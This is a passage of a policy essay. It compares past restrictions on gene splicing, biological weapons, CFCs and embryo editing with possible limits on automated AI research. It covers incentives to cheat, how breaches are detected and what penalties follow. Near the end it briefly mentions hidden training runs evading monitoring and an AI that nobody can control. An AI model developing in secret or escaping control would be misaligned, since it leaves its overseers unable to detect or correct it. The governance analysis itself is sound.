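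The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol came after 2010. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and elsewhere discovered it from air measurements at 13 remote sites, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). The measurements showed that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was falling too slowly. Annual emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018. Scientists used data from stations in Asia to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

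Investigators then talked to foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed using CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* says the investigators spoke to 21 companies in all, one of which had put up a sign calling itself a farming plant. After the discovery became public in 2018, China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes.

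The Montreal Protocol survived several years of cheating. Compliance may still be incomplete. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* infers that factories making other chemicals are producing CFCs without reporting them.

### Heritable gene editing

A child whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015, leading scientists agreed that creating such children would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. By 2018, Chinese guidelines prohibited implanting edited embryos, and the US Congress had barred regulators from considering applications to try it.

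In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not stopped him. A journalist found the trial in a public registry shortly before the announcement. He Jiankui wanted the world to know about his work, but someone who only wanted to sell the procedure might have kept it quiet, and edited children don't look different from others.

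A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. By 2025 no one else was publicly known to have produced a baby from an edited embryo, although American startups had begun raising money for embryo-editing research.

The medical case for He Jiankui's experiment was weak. The fathers had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, and parents can have their embryos screened for most inherited diseases. The rule against starting pregnancies with edited embryos has mostly held, but there has not yet been a large group of customers with no alternative to editing.

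### The five features compared

| | Prize for breaking the rule | Capable actors | Visibility of breaches | Substitutes | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Small in 1974, large by 1977 | Many laboratories | Low | Synthetic genes | Loss of public funding |
| Biological weapons | Military, uncertain for a nuclear power | Many states | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None in practice |
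| CFCs | Small savings | A few large producers, many small ones | High, after a delay | Yes, and profitable | Trade bans for outsiders, loss of aid |
| Embryo editing | Fame and a small market | Many clinics and laboratories | Low unless announced | Embryo screening | Prison in China |
| Automated AI research | Very large | A few at the frontier | High for sites, low for their use | Partial | Small fines, none for moving too fast |

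Automated AI research rates worst of the five on the size of the prize. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year business worldwide, and Anthropic alone now takes in more than 60 times as much. The foam companies cheated for much less. PlasticsToday reports that CFC-11 was typically cheaper by about $150 a tonne. At the top of NOAA's range, illegal production added 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11 in foam and other products. The total saving would then be about $110 million over several years, less than Anthropic takes in each day. If many companies will break a rule for that amount, a frontier developer that thinks nobody is watching has a far stronger temptation to do so.

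The number of companies involved is more encouraging for restriction. Fewer than six major companies dominated CFC production, and a similar number now train the most capable models. Negotiating with a small group is easier, although two companies are enough to start a race. But the group could grow, since Chinese developers are not far behind.

People who think AI can be restricted point out that a large computing site is much easier to see than a laboratory bench. One researcher with a plasmid could break the DNA rules, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a building and a large supply of electricity. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if AI needs big facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But he adds that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Monitoring stations could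 expose cheating on CFC-11 because the gas escaped into the air, where they could identify it. A data centre gives off heat whatever its chips are doing, so a restriction on automated research would also need the proposed logs, evaluators and chip monitoring.

AI companies have partial substitutes for self-improving AI. They can keep selling their present models and have people do more of the research, so customers would keep what they already have but get the next model later. Under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont could sell its former CFC customers something more profitable, and no frontier developer has an equally good alternative. But a slower method is much less of a handicap if every rival has to use it too.

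Penalties for automated research are weak today, but governments could change them faster than the other four features. The Montreal Protocol suggests that restricting access to markets and supplies may work better than fines. Countries that agreed to limit the pace of AI development could refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy AI services from them. This would do more to persuade a country to join than a $1 million fine, at least if it couldn't make enough chips itself.

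### How far the comparison goes

Researchers have collected many more cases of technological restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have profited from but gave up because of harm to others. The group has investigated three cases on its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists CFCs as a plausible case that it has not investigated. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, DuPont hardly fits the project's definition, because it expected to profit from the CFC ban.

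*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists weapons that countries never built and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas has said his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need more analysis.

We can't use such lists to estimate how often restraint works, because their compilers looked for cases where somebody held back. Adding failures such as the Soviet programme helps, but still leaves out the technologies that nobody tried to restrict. Maas argues that there is also an opposite bias, because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built, while abandoned ones get little mention or leave no public record. Both biases are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger.

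The reasons for restraint are also hard to establish. For example, Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to cultural preferences, including the idea that petrol cars were more masculine. Poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause, and if they were, abandoning electric cars meant giving up less.

A related objection is that many restrained technologies weren't very profitable. The three investigated cases look like strong counterexamples. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and Korzekwa thinks that infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But he says it is unclear who could have captured this value. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by selling the same vaccine a month earlier. He expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those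 from nuclear power or geoengineering. A comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that profits from AI arrive sooner, since a company can train and release a model within a year. Maas similarly argues that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way.

The most important difference is that automated AI research makes its developers better at developing AI. A chemical company that waited a year to sell a substitute lost a year of sales, but an AI company that waits also does its later research with a weaker tool. If the returns to research are above 1, the loss from the delay keeps growing, so a rule on AI research might become harder to follow the longer it lasted. By contrast, the gain from cheating on CFC-11 stayed at around $150 a tonne. Gene splicing is a partial exception among the older technologies, since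 it gave biologists a much better tool for studying genes. Researchers became less careful about the rules once its commercial value was clear.

Restrictions on AI may also have to work better than the earlier ones did. Korzekwa notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. NOAA estimates that the several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions will add less than 2.5% to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere, provided that emissions stay down. The ozone layer could withstand that, but discovering a hidden training run several years later would be useless if the run had produced an AI that nobody can control.

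Some sceptics think that restricting AI would fail because research would move to countries with looser rules, or eventually onto personal computers. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that such fears have not come true with other technologies. A small example is the biotechnology company Biogen, which in 1982 was negotiating to expand in Cambridge, Massachusetts, despite the city's unusually strict rules on recombinant DNA. Its new plant would grow modified bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. That June, city officials questioned the company sharply after a technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts. Companies may put up with strict rules to stay near the people and equipment they need. Frontier AI developers can't easily move either, because they depend on scarce chips, electricity and skilled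 staff. But their software can move, and each improvement in algorithms lets a smaller site do the same work.
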